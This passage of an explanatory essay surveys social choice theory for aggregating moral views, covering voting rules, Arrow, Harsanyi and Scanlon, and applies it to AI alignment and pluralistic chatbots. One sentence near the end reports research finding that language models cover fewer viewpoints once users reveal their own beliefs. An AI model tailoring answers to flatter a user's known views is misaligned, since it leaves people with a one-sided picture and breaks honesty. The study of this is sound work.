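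The theorem also shows only that no rule can handle every possible profile in the way Arrow wanted, which leaves open whether there is an obvious answer for the profile a group actually has. Ian Little raised an early version of this objection in 1952. He wrote that if people's tastes changed, there would be a new world and a new order, and he saw no need for the new order to match the old one in any particular way. The philosopher Susan Hurley made a related point about one person weighing several moral values. Unlike a voter's preference, the ranking of two acts by a value such as honesty cannot change, so she saw no reason to demand a procedure that would work for every possible ranking.

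### Proofs in favour of rival rules

Arrow's approach can also be used to defend a rule, by finding conditions that only that rule meets. May's theorem of 1952 does this for majority voting between two options.

H. Peyton Young did the same for the Borda count in 1974. Among rules that treat voters alike, he proved that it is the only one that meets these conditions:

- It treats the options alike.
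- If there is only one voter, that voter's favourite wins.
- If, for every pair of options, as many people prefer one as prefer the other, all the options tie.
- If two separate groups vote and some options win in both, exactly those options win when the groups vote together.

Every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner violates the last condition, which Young called consistency, even though the condition sounds hard to reject. Suppose six people are evenly divided among the rankings A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C. No option has an advantage over the others, so a fair rule must declare a tie. In a second group, two people rank the options A, B, C and one ranks them B, A, C, so A wins. Consistency requires A to win when all nine vote together, and under the Borda count it does, with 11 points to 10 for B and 6 for C. But B beats both A and C by 5 to 4 in head-to-head votes among the nine,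 so B is the Condorcet winner.

Defenders of the Borda count can say that adding six people whose views balance perfectly should not change the result. Defenders of the Condorcet winner can say that five of the nine people prefer B to A, and that no abstract condition should override them. Young's proof cannot settle this, because anyone who wants B to win will reject his consistency condition. Similar proofs exist for pairwise majority voting with more than two options, and for plurality when the ballot asks only for a favourite. They show what choosing a rule commits people to, but not which commitments people should accept.

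Even May's condition that a rule must treat both options alike can be disputed on moral questions. A jury that needs ten of twelve votes to convict does not meet it, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The vote on Anthropic's public constitution also favoured leaving principles out, since a principle was included only if both groups strongly supported it.

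### Riker's argument

Riker argued against a view he called populism. According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, he took populism to claim that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law. Both claims assume that votes can reveal what the people want. Riker denied this because several fair rules can give different results from the same rankings, and because a majority cycle lets whoever controls the agenda choose the winner. He also thought that tactical voting hides what people prefer. *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, a critical blog post, quotes his conclusion that "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones". He valued elections only because they let voters remove officials.

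His main examples came from American history, and several concerned moral questions. He claimed to find majority cycles behind the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, which would have banned slavery in land taken from Mexico, and the Powell amendment of 1956, which would have denied federal money to segregated schools. He also argued that politicians had split an established majority by raising slavery as a new issue, and that this manipulation led to the Civil War.

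The main reply to Riker, as Ingham (2013) notes, has been to dispute his facts. In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie re-examined every serious published example of a cycle, including Riker's, and concluded that almost all the claims were mistaken. He found no cycle behind the Wilmot Proviso or the Powell amendment. He also found that members of Congress had openly told colleagues they were voting tactically, so observers could tell tactical votes from sincere ones, which Riker had said was impossible. Even if some politicians raised slavery for tactical reasons, the votes could still show what people thought of it.

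In 1986, Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn instead challenged Riker's idea of a popular will. Riker assumed that the voting result would have to define that will, so two different results would mean two wills or none. Coleman and Ferejohn argued that a vote can be imperfect evidence of what would serve the common good. Several rules may then give a small range of answers, none of them meaningless. For the 25 people who disagreed about giving to the poor, the rules gave different answers about the duty of the well-off, but none gave 50 per cent.

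As Mackie points out, this reply is not enough by itself. If the result could be any of the options depending on the rule, a vote would be poor evidence of anything. Whether a vote is good evidence therefore depends largely on how often cycles occur and how much the rules' results usually differ.

### Cycles and disagreements in real votes

With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6 per cent) form a cycle. If every combination is equally likely, a very large electorate has no Condorcet winner about 9 per cent of the time with three options and about 25 per cent of the time with five.

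Real electorates do not rank options at random. If a million people did, the lead in a head-to-head vote would typically be about 1,000 votes, and either option could have it by chance. But if even 50.5 per cent of the population prefers A to B, A's expected lead is 10,000 votes, and chance will almost never reverse it. A cycle then appears only if the population's own majority preferences form one. Mackie slightly overstates the point when he writes that any departure from random rankings makes cycles rarer as electorates grow. A population that leaned slightly towards A over B, B over C and C over A would produce a cycle almost every time.

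In a 2014 review, Adrian van Deemen counted 25 cycles in 265 real elections from 37 studies, or 9.4 per cent. The true rate may be lower, since researchers are more likely to write about an election if it contains a cycle.

Cycles are a greater worry when a question has several dimensions, like an abortion law with both a time limit and exceptions. In theory, a chair could then lead a group from almost any law to almost any other through a series of majority votes. But voters who look ahead will usually choose an option from the uncovered set, which Tarsney recommended for conflicts between moral theories. William Bianco and colleagues found in 2006 that 93 per cent of the results in earlier voting experiments fell within this set. It is usually small and central, but when people are dividing money among themselves, it can include nearly every division.

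Mackie also reports that common voting rules tend to agree when researchers apply them to real voters' rankings. The earlier cases support him only in part. In the British votes of 1990 and the Irish Assembly, the median, pairwise voting and, on most assumptions, the Borda count agreed, but plurality chose an option that a majority opposed. In the driverless car study, averaging and a Borda count on the fitted models nearly always agreed. But the economists' median and mean for pure time preference give very different weights to future deaths, and GiveWell's figures for the value of a life would also depend heavily on the rule. The mean and the median can differ more in these cases because a moral weight can be any number, whereas an election has a fixed list of candidates.

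Even with a fixed list of options, the rules can disagree. In one of Mackie's examples, 51 people rank three options A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 14 rank them C, B, A. A is the Condorcet winner, but B wins the Borda count by 135 points to 102. Mackie sees both rules as reasonable ways of finding the centre of a group's opinion. If the options are tax rates, A and B may be so close that the difference matters little, but on a moral question, the 49 people who rank A last may find it intolerable.

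Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, distinguishes Riker's claim that Arrow's theorem leaves no general will from a further argument that begins once a society has chosen a rule. Mackie's evidence is more useful against the charge that results are arbitrary in practice, but it cannot show whether A or B is the will of those 100 people. Critics also accuse Mackie of exaggerating what his opponents believe. According to *Public Choice Defended*, the claim that voting is incoherent usually refers to instability among outcomes that could each win a majority, and a democracy with that instability is still far better than dictatorship.

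### If there is a right answer

The disagreement between rules is easier to resolve if the question has a right answer, because the best rule is then the one most likely to find it. For two options, Condorcet's jury theorem favours majority voting. Suppose each of 101 people has probability p of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

Σ C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(101 − k), summed over k from 51 to 101

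where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. If p is 0.6, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent in a group of 25. If p is 0.51, the figure for 101 people is only 58 per cent. As the group grows, the probability approaches 1 when p is above one half, and 0 when p is below it.

The result is much weaker when people copy one another. If the 101 people repeat what they read in five newspapers with about equal numbers of readers, and each newspaper is independently right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 68 per cent of the time. Voters who share the same misleading evidence have a similar problem, because adding more voters does not improve the evidence.

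When the right answer is a number, the best rule depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Suppose everyone reports the true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the most likely true value is the arithmetic mean of the answers, which minimizes the sum of squared distances to them. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more very large errors, the most likely true value is the median, which minimizes the sum of distances.

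| Shape of the errors | Better rule | Extra people the other rule needs for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Mean | 57 per cent |
| Laplace | Median | 100 per cent |

The last column applies to large groups. In a small group whose estimates are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 62, the mean is 20 and the median is 10. Someone who believes the errors are normally distributed has to take the 62 seriously, while someone who expects occasional wild guesses can treat it as one of them. Neither rule corrects the error if everyone errs in the same direction.

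Applying any of this to a moral question assumes that the question has a right answer independent of the vote. Many philosophers deny that such moral facts exist. GiveWell has doubts too, and Adler's ideal advisers create moral facts instead of discovering them. Riker also rejected any independent standard that voters could aim at.

People who believe in moral facts still have to assume that voters are better than chance at finding them. Anyone can weigh an ox to see how the errors in people's guesses are distributed, but nobody can measure the accuracy of a moral vote without already knowing the right answer. A group that is right 60 per cent of the time may feel no surer of itself than one that is right 40 per cent of the time, yet the theorem recommends following the majority in the first group and the minority in the second.

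### Baum's objection

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, raises the same difficulty about the wisdom of crowds. To claim that many people's views lead to better results, one needs a standard for "better", and it would be circular to take that standard from the crowd. His wider target is the proposal that artificial intelligence should follow society's ethical views so that its designers don't have to impose their own. He argues that society has no single ethical view to follow, because the designers must first make three decisions:

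- Standing: whose views count?
- Measurement: how does anyone find out what those views are?
- Aggregation: which rule combines them?

A group cannot make every decision about who belongs to it and how it votes, because it needs members and a voting rule before it can decide anything. In countries where only men could vote, for example, men decided whether to let women vote.

Whose views are counted can affect the result far more than the voting rule. Baum notes that about a quarter of all people are under 15, and that future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. He also considers robots that look after livestock. If they learned their values only from farm managers, they might treat the animals even worse than human workers do. Giving votes to AI systems is also difficult because anyone who can copy a system can create more voters.

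Measuring people's views is not neutral either. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6 per cent to infinity, partly because the studies used different methods. An environmentalist who drives fast shows different values in her driving than in her answers to a questionnaire. Asking what she would think after ideal reflection still requires someone to decide how long she reflects and whether she does it alone or with others.

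Baum accepts that the choice of aggregation rule doesn't matter if everyone agrees. He could also have conceded that it sometimes doesn't matter when people disagree, because different rules can produce the same result. The 81 members of the Irish Assembly held four different positions, but if their views were single-peaked, the median, the Borda count and pairwise voting all give 12 weeks. A designer would therefore not be imposing a view by choosing among those three rules. The designer would still have to justify excluding plurality, but that is fairly easy when a majority rejects the plurality winner.

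Even when the voting rules agree, they cannot settle the other two decisions, which are whose views to count and which question to ask. The Assembly's median rose from 12 to 22 weeks when only the 52 supporters of legal abortion on request were counted. In GiveWell's survey, the same people valued a young child's life more than twice as highly when they chose between programmes as when they said what they would pay.

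However, we can test how much such choices matter. Suppose 27 children had joined the 81 Irish members, making up a quarter of the enlarged group. The median would have changed to "never" only if at least 26 of the children had chosen it. If all 27 had chosen 22 weeks, one of the two middle people would have chosen 12 weeks and the other 22. The 12-week result is therefore fairly robust to the exclusion of children.

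The test works less well when the moral disagreement is about who counts. Someone who thinks a foetus has the same moral status as a child may also think that somebody should have voted on its behalf, which most supporters of legal abortion would reject. The group would then have to take a side on abortion before deciding who should vote on it. Discounting raises a similar problem. A group that gives future people votes has already decided that their interests count, and one that leaves them out needs a reason why only the living should decide.

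## Whether one aggregate may be imposed on people who reject it

Suppose the 25 people who disagreed about giving to the poor settle who may vote and agree that the Borda count best represents their collective view. The result is 10 per cent. The seven who think the well-off owe nothing can accept that this is the group's view and still ask why they should pay.

Choosing the best rule for combining moral views does not settle why its result should bind people who reject that result. A result can also be binding when a better rule was available. Many British voters think plurality is a bad way to elect MPs, but few conclude that they may ignore the laws those MPs pass.

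### An equal say

Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), starts from the fact that people need common decisions even though they disagree about justice, so they can't justify a law to everyone by saying it is just. He argues that majority voting gives each person's view the most weight it can have while everyone's view counts equally. A coin toss would also treat people equally, but their opinions would have no effect on the result.

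In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals. Everyone's judgment about justice is fallible and tends to favour their own interests. Someone who overrides a fair vote because she is sure she is right puts her judgment above everyone else's, and the others can reasonably object that she is treating them as inferiors.

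The argument for giving everyone an equal say supports majority voting when there are two options. It is much less decisive when there are three or more, because plurality, the Borda count and pairwise voting all treat voters alike, so it cannot settle a choice between 0, 1 and 10 per cent. It does count against giving some people extra votes on a moral question, and against requiring a two-thirds majority, which favours people who like the existing law.

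### A procedure that tends to decide well

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund thinks fairness alone cannot explain why a vote should bind anyone, since a coin toss is also fair. But he also rejects rule by experts. Even if some people know better, others can reasonably doubt any list of them, and knowing better does not give a person the right to command. He therefore looks for a procedure that people of all reasonable points of view can accept as better than chance and better than any other procedure they could all accept. He thinks democracy with open discussion meets this standard.

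Estlund compares a vote to a jury trial. If a fair trial ends in a conviction, a jailer should not release the prisoner just because she thinks the jury made a mistake. Similarly, an outvoted citizen can have a duty to obey even if she still believes the majority is wrong.

This argument supports whichever rule makes the fewest mistakes, as long as people can see that it does. Nobody can directly measure how often a rule gets moral questions wrong, so Estlund points to disasters that nearly everyone recognises, such as famine and genocide, and argues that a procedure that avoids them is probably good at other questions too. That may be a good reason to prefer democracy to dictatorship, but it doesn't help us choose between the median and the Borda count.

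### Principles that people could accept

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. He compares individuals' objections to a principle one by one instead of adding them together. In his example, equipment has fallen on Jones at a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Suppose each of a million viewers would lose 1 unit of welfare from the interruption, and Jones would lose 1,000 from waiting. Adding up the losses favours continuing the broadcast, by 1,000,000 to 1,000. Scanlon would compare Jones's loss of 1,000 with each viewer's loss of 1, and conclude that the station must rescue Jones.

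Requiring principles that no one could reasonably reject supports choosing the principle whose strongest objection is weaker than the strongest objection to any alternative, which is quite different from taking a vote. But people who disagree about abortion also disagree about which objections are reasonable. Opponents of abortion think the foetus has the strongest possible objection to a permissive law, and supporters of abortion rights think a woman forced to continue a pregnancy has the strongest possible objection to a restrictive one. If both objections are reasonable grounds for rejection, no law passes the test.

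In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that people with different religions and philosophies may still endorse the same constitution and basic rights, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. It supports requiring something close to unanimity on this shared framework, and ordinary voting within it. Deciding what belongs to the framework is difficult. In a footnote, Rawls wrote that any reasonable balance of the relevant political values would give a woman a right to end a pregnancy in the first three months. He later said that he had only been stating an opinion.

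### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that supports one specific rule, the weighted sum. It assumes that:

- Each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. This means that she can give every outcome a number, and that a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The group's preferences obey the same axioms.
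- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group, and if everyone is indifferent, so is the group.
- Everyone agrees about the probabilities.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The proof relies on gambles. By the third assumption, the group's number for an option can depend only on the members' numbers. If a coin toss decides between two options, each member's number for the toss is halfway between her numbers for the options, and the group's must be halfway too. The only formulas that always have this property are weighted sums, with or without an added constant.

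Each assumption is open to challenge. The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a drug and there is only one dose. Giving it to Ann produces a utility of 1 for her and 0 for Bob, while tossing a coin gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. With equal weights, both plans total 1, so the group must be indifferent between them, even though many people think the coin toss is fairer.

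The last assumption matters because people can agree on a policy for opposite reasons. Suppose one side will gain 1 unit and the other will lose 1 if a law reduces abortions, and the reverse if it increases them. Each side is 80 per cent sure that it will be the one to gain, so both expect to gain 0.6 and they support the law unanimously. Yet if the two sides are weighted equally, the total is zero whatever happens.

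The theorem also doesn't specify the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone with an equal chance of being any member of the group. Rawls imagined a similar "veil of ignorance" but thought people behind it would protect the worst-off. If one policy gives three people 10, 10 and 1, and another gives each of them 6, Harsanyi's chooser picks the first because its average is 7, and Rawls's picks the second.

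*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the theorem fits best when preferences are about people's own welfare. If the utilities also reflect moral views, a popular child's welfare counts once in her own utility and again in the utility of everyone who cares about her. Even a perfect sum would not explain why someone who ends up worse off, or thinks the result is wrong, has to go along with it.

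### The group that always loses

Suppose a society of 100 people decides everything by 60 votes to 40. If the 40 who lose are effectively random each time, each person wins about 60 per cent of the time and has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing ten votes in a row. If the same 40 always vote together, they lose all ten, even though the published results are still 60 to 40.

Christiano accepts that this limits a majority's authority. People who never get their way can see that the society is not treating them as equals, so they have less reason to obey. Waldron replied in a 2006 article that losing a vote is not in itself tyranny, but becomes so when the majority takes away the rights of the people it outvoted. On that view, the 29 Irish members who answered "never" suffered no tyranny merely by losing. They could object that the victims were the unborn, who had no vote.

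One remedy is to let people save their votes. If a group of 100 is split 60 to 40 and everyone gets ten votes to use across ten decisions, a majority that spreads its votes evenly casts 60 on each. The minority has 400 votes, so it can win six decisions by putting about 66 on each. The majority would soon learn to concentrate its votes too, but each side would then be more likely to win the decisions it cared about most.

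### Rights and convictions that do not trade off

Many philosophers think some decisions should not be made by vote. Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, meaning that a benefit to the majority does not justify overriding them. Jeremy Waldron answers that people disagree about which rights exist. In the abortion debate, one side appeals to a woman's right to decide and the other to a right to life, so somebody has to choose between them. Judges also settle such disputes by voting. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion by five votes to four.

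Waldron's answer is weaker when the right in question is the right to vote. A majority that takes away the minority's vote cannot defend itself by saying that everyone had an equal say, and Christiano holds that a majority has no authority to do this.

A related objection is that some people hold convictions they will not trade for anything. Harsanyi's first assumption fails for the many people in Kenya and Ghana who refused to trade a child's life for any amount of cash, because no finite number can represent their view. Voting works better here because it needs only a ranking. For example, the MPs who wanted an 18-week abortion limit in 1990 could still vote for 22 weeks. But a vote counts an absolute conviction the same as a mild opinion, and people with absolute convictions may feel that no procedure could oblige them to act against their convictions.

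### Who chooses the rule?

Baum argued that a group needs a voting rule before it can vote on which voting rule to use. Sometimes each candidate rule would win a vote held under that same rule. Suppose 55 of 100 people want to decide by simple majority and 45 want to require two-thirds. If the vote is held by simple majority, the group adopts simple majority, but if the group already needs two-thirds to change anything, it keeps the two-thirds requirement.

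In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) accepts that this could lead to a regress, but suggests that public debate can still show which proposals have the most support. People can also have good reason to accept a rule they would not have chosen. For example, every country needs to pick a side of the road to drive on, and people who preferred the other side have little to complain about. A voting rule is more open to objection because it can favour one side, but it is easier to accept if the group adopted it before anyone knew whom it would help.

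### Ways to avoid a single answer

A group can sometimes reduce the number of people living under a decision they reject. The table uses the earlier example of 60 people who always outvote the same 40.

| Procedure | Decisions that the 40 win | People who get their way, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | none | 60 |
| Lottery weighted by support | 40 per cent | 52 |
| Two-thirds majority, existing law suits the 60 | none | 60 |
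| Two-thirds majority, existing law suits the 40 | all | 40 |
| Each group has its own law | each group decides for itself | 100 |

**Separate places.** The last row is possible only if the two groups live apart. More often, they are partly mixed, and separate laws help only some people. If 70 of 100 people in the north and 35 of 100 in the south want to permit something, a joint vote permits it by 105 to 95 and leaves 95 people under a law they oppose. Separate votes reduce that number to 65. Each region still has a minority that opposes its law, and people can cross the border, as thousands of Irish women did to get abortions. Separate laws also won't satisfy people who think an act is murder, because they object to it wherever it happens.

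Letting each person act on their own view works well for donors with different moral weights. It fails when people disagree about whether a choice harms someone else, because leaving the choice to individuals can be what one side wants, as with letting each woman decide about abortion. A law can still exempt objectors from taking part. Britain's Abortion Act of 1967 allows doctors to refuse to participate in most abortions, though this makes access harder where many refuse.

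**Lotteries.** A weighted lottery gives the 40 a fair share of wins, but on average eight fewer people get their way than under majority voting. It can also choose a view that nearly everyone finds abhorrent. A view with 1 per cent support has a 63 per cent chance of winning at least once in 100 decisions. (A maximal lottery avoids this when there is a Condorcet winner, but then the 40 never win.)

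A two-thirds supermajority rule makes it harder to pass new laws that harm a minority, but it also makes it harder to repeal old ones. With 100 voters, 34 people can preserve a law that 66 want to abolish.

The two sides can bargain by trading concessions, but the result depends on what each could get without a deal. John Nash's standard solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If they are dividing $100 and would get nothing without a deal, they take $50 each. If one side would get $40 without a deal and the other nothing, the first side takes $70. Bargaining therefore favours the more powerful side, and people who refuse to trade a conviction may have nothing to offer.

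A group could require near-unanimity and act only where almost everyone agrees. Its rules would then bind few dissenters, but any question the rules left open would depend on existing practice or on whoever was strongest.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people can keep separate answers when one person's choice has little effect on others, since they lose only the benefits of cooperation. If the choice seriously harms others, they need a common rule. Having no common rule is often itself an answer. For example, if the law sets no limit on abortion, it permits abortion at any stage.

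### Fair principles for AI

Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, applied these arguments to artificial intelligence in 2020. Even if someone discovered the true moral theory, he argued, reasonable people would still reject it, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on them. The task is to find principles that people with different moral views can accept as fair. He considered three sources:

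- A worldwide overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights. Rights against violence have wide support but leave many questions open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance and have less support.
- Principles that people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. He thought they would want safe systems under human control, and might require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people.
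- Voting and public discussion, which can show that people have actually endorsed the principles.

Gabriel thought they could be combined and did not choose between them. He was also cautious about claims that a consensus already exists. A review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that they converged on principles such as fairness and transparency but differed on what these meant. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa and Central and South America were under-represented.

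Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, proposed that AI systems should follow only preferences that a society clearly holds. If nearly everyone prefers A to B and A to C but people disagree about B and C, a system must not choose B or C when A is available, but it has no guidance for choosing between B and C. People may agree to leave some of these choices to whoever operates the system, but political institutions have to settle others. Korinek and Balwit also expect larger groups to agree on less, so a chatbot that serves the whole world would have the least guidance.

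This resembles Adler's Unanimity Rule with a lower threshold. As in the argument for his rule, agreement can shrink from one comparison to the next, so lowering the threshold to 90 per cent can mean approving A over B and B over C but not A over C. It can even produce a cycle, though only with at least ten options, because anyone with a consistent ranking must reject at least one step in the cycle and at most 10 per cent of people reject each step.

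### Negotiated rules for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea of one powerful system that maximises humanity's combined preferences. They argue that no developer has an incentive to build one and that it would concentrate enormous power. They propose instead that the people affected negotiate separate standards for each role, so that an assistant follows the norms of a good assistant and a driverless car follows the rules of the road.

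These standards need not count everyone equally. Copyright holders could have a veto over a chatbot that reproduces their stories, even if most users would enjoy it. When people judge whether an answer is harmful, developers could give priority to the judgments of those it would hurt, or even base the decision on the strongest objection alone.

If negotiations fail, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following the rules that people would have agreed to. Dworkin had already objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. A person who refused a deal has not consented to it, even if a model predicts that a reasonable version of her would have. The proposal also depends on who counts as affected and on whether the bargaining starts from a fair position. If it doesn't, the largest companies will get the better deal.

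It may also be hard to tell whether a system follows the agreed standard. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how closely language models follow organisations' own decision-making methods. In one field, models with about equally accurate final answers differed greatly in how closely they followed these methods, so checking only the answers would not reveal whose values a model was applying.

### Three kinds of pluralistic chatbot

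*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. Suppose 50 per cent of residents want many more, 30 per cent want more with exemptions, and 20 per cent want no change.

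- An Overton pluralistic model presents all three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a public considers acceptable.
- A steerable model answers from a perspective that the user specifies, such as giving priority to people who have difficulty walking.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as residents do, so half of its answers favour many more car-free streets.

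Steerable and distributional models correspond to individual choice and the weighted lottery, and they have similar drawbacks. Sorensen and colleagues note that a distributional model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, while a steerable one may reduce a group to a stereotype. An Overton model does not select one view, but it can create false balance between strong and weak positions.

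They also found that ordinary training tends to reduce the distributional kind. They measured the distance between models' answers to opinion polls and those of Americans, where 0 means identical. For one version of Llama 2, the distance rose from 0.37 before the training that makes a model helpful and safe to 0.53 afterwards, and for Gemma it rose from 0.36 to 0.52. These are old models, and in one test GPT-3's distance fell.

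### What newer studies found

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the reply that Overton pluralism is compatible with existing training because long answers usually include several views. However, in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 60 questions with 1,208 people representative of the United States. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means an answer covers every viewpoint.

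Developers can train a model directly to cover more views. An earlier method combined answers from several models, each representing a different community, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to give several perspectives itself. Flattery is another problem. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views once users reveal what they believe, so people who have already taken a side may hear the least about opposing views.

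Stray and colleagues point out that adding one group's perspective to an answer can reduce another group's approval of it. On each of their 20 American issues, at least one answer had an approval score above 0.60 out of 1 on both sides. But on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers that there were no "two sides of this coin".

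A model can also match a population's overall views while misrepresenting every group in it. In an example by Wu and Bodhwani, 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, equally large group prefer an option, but a model reverses the two figures. Its overall figure of 50 per cent is correct, although it is wrong by 60 points about each group. Their survey of 70 works on pluralistic models and related subjects found none that, under its strict criteria, tested whether models cover the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

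All three kinds of model still need a common decision about their limits. For Overton models, Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support for an answer to count as reasonable. With a threshold of 10 per cent, a chatbot describing the Irish Assembly's views on abortion without a stated reason would leave out "no time limit", which four of the 81 members chose. At 4 per cent, it would include all four positions. People whose view is left out are subject to the threshold whether or not they accept it.
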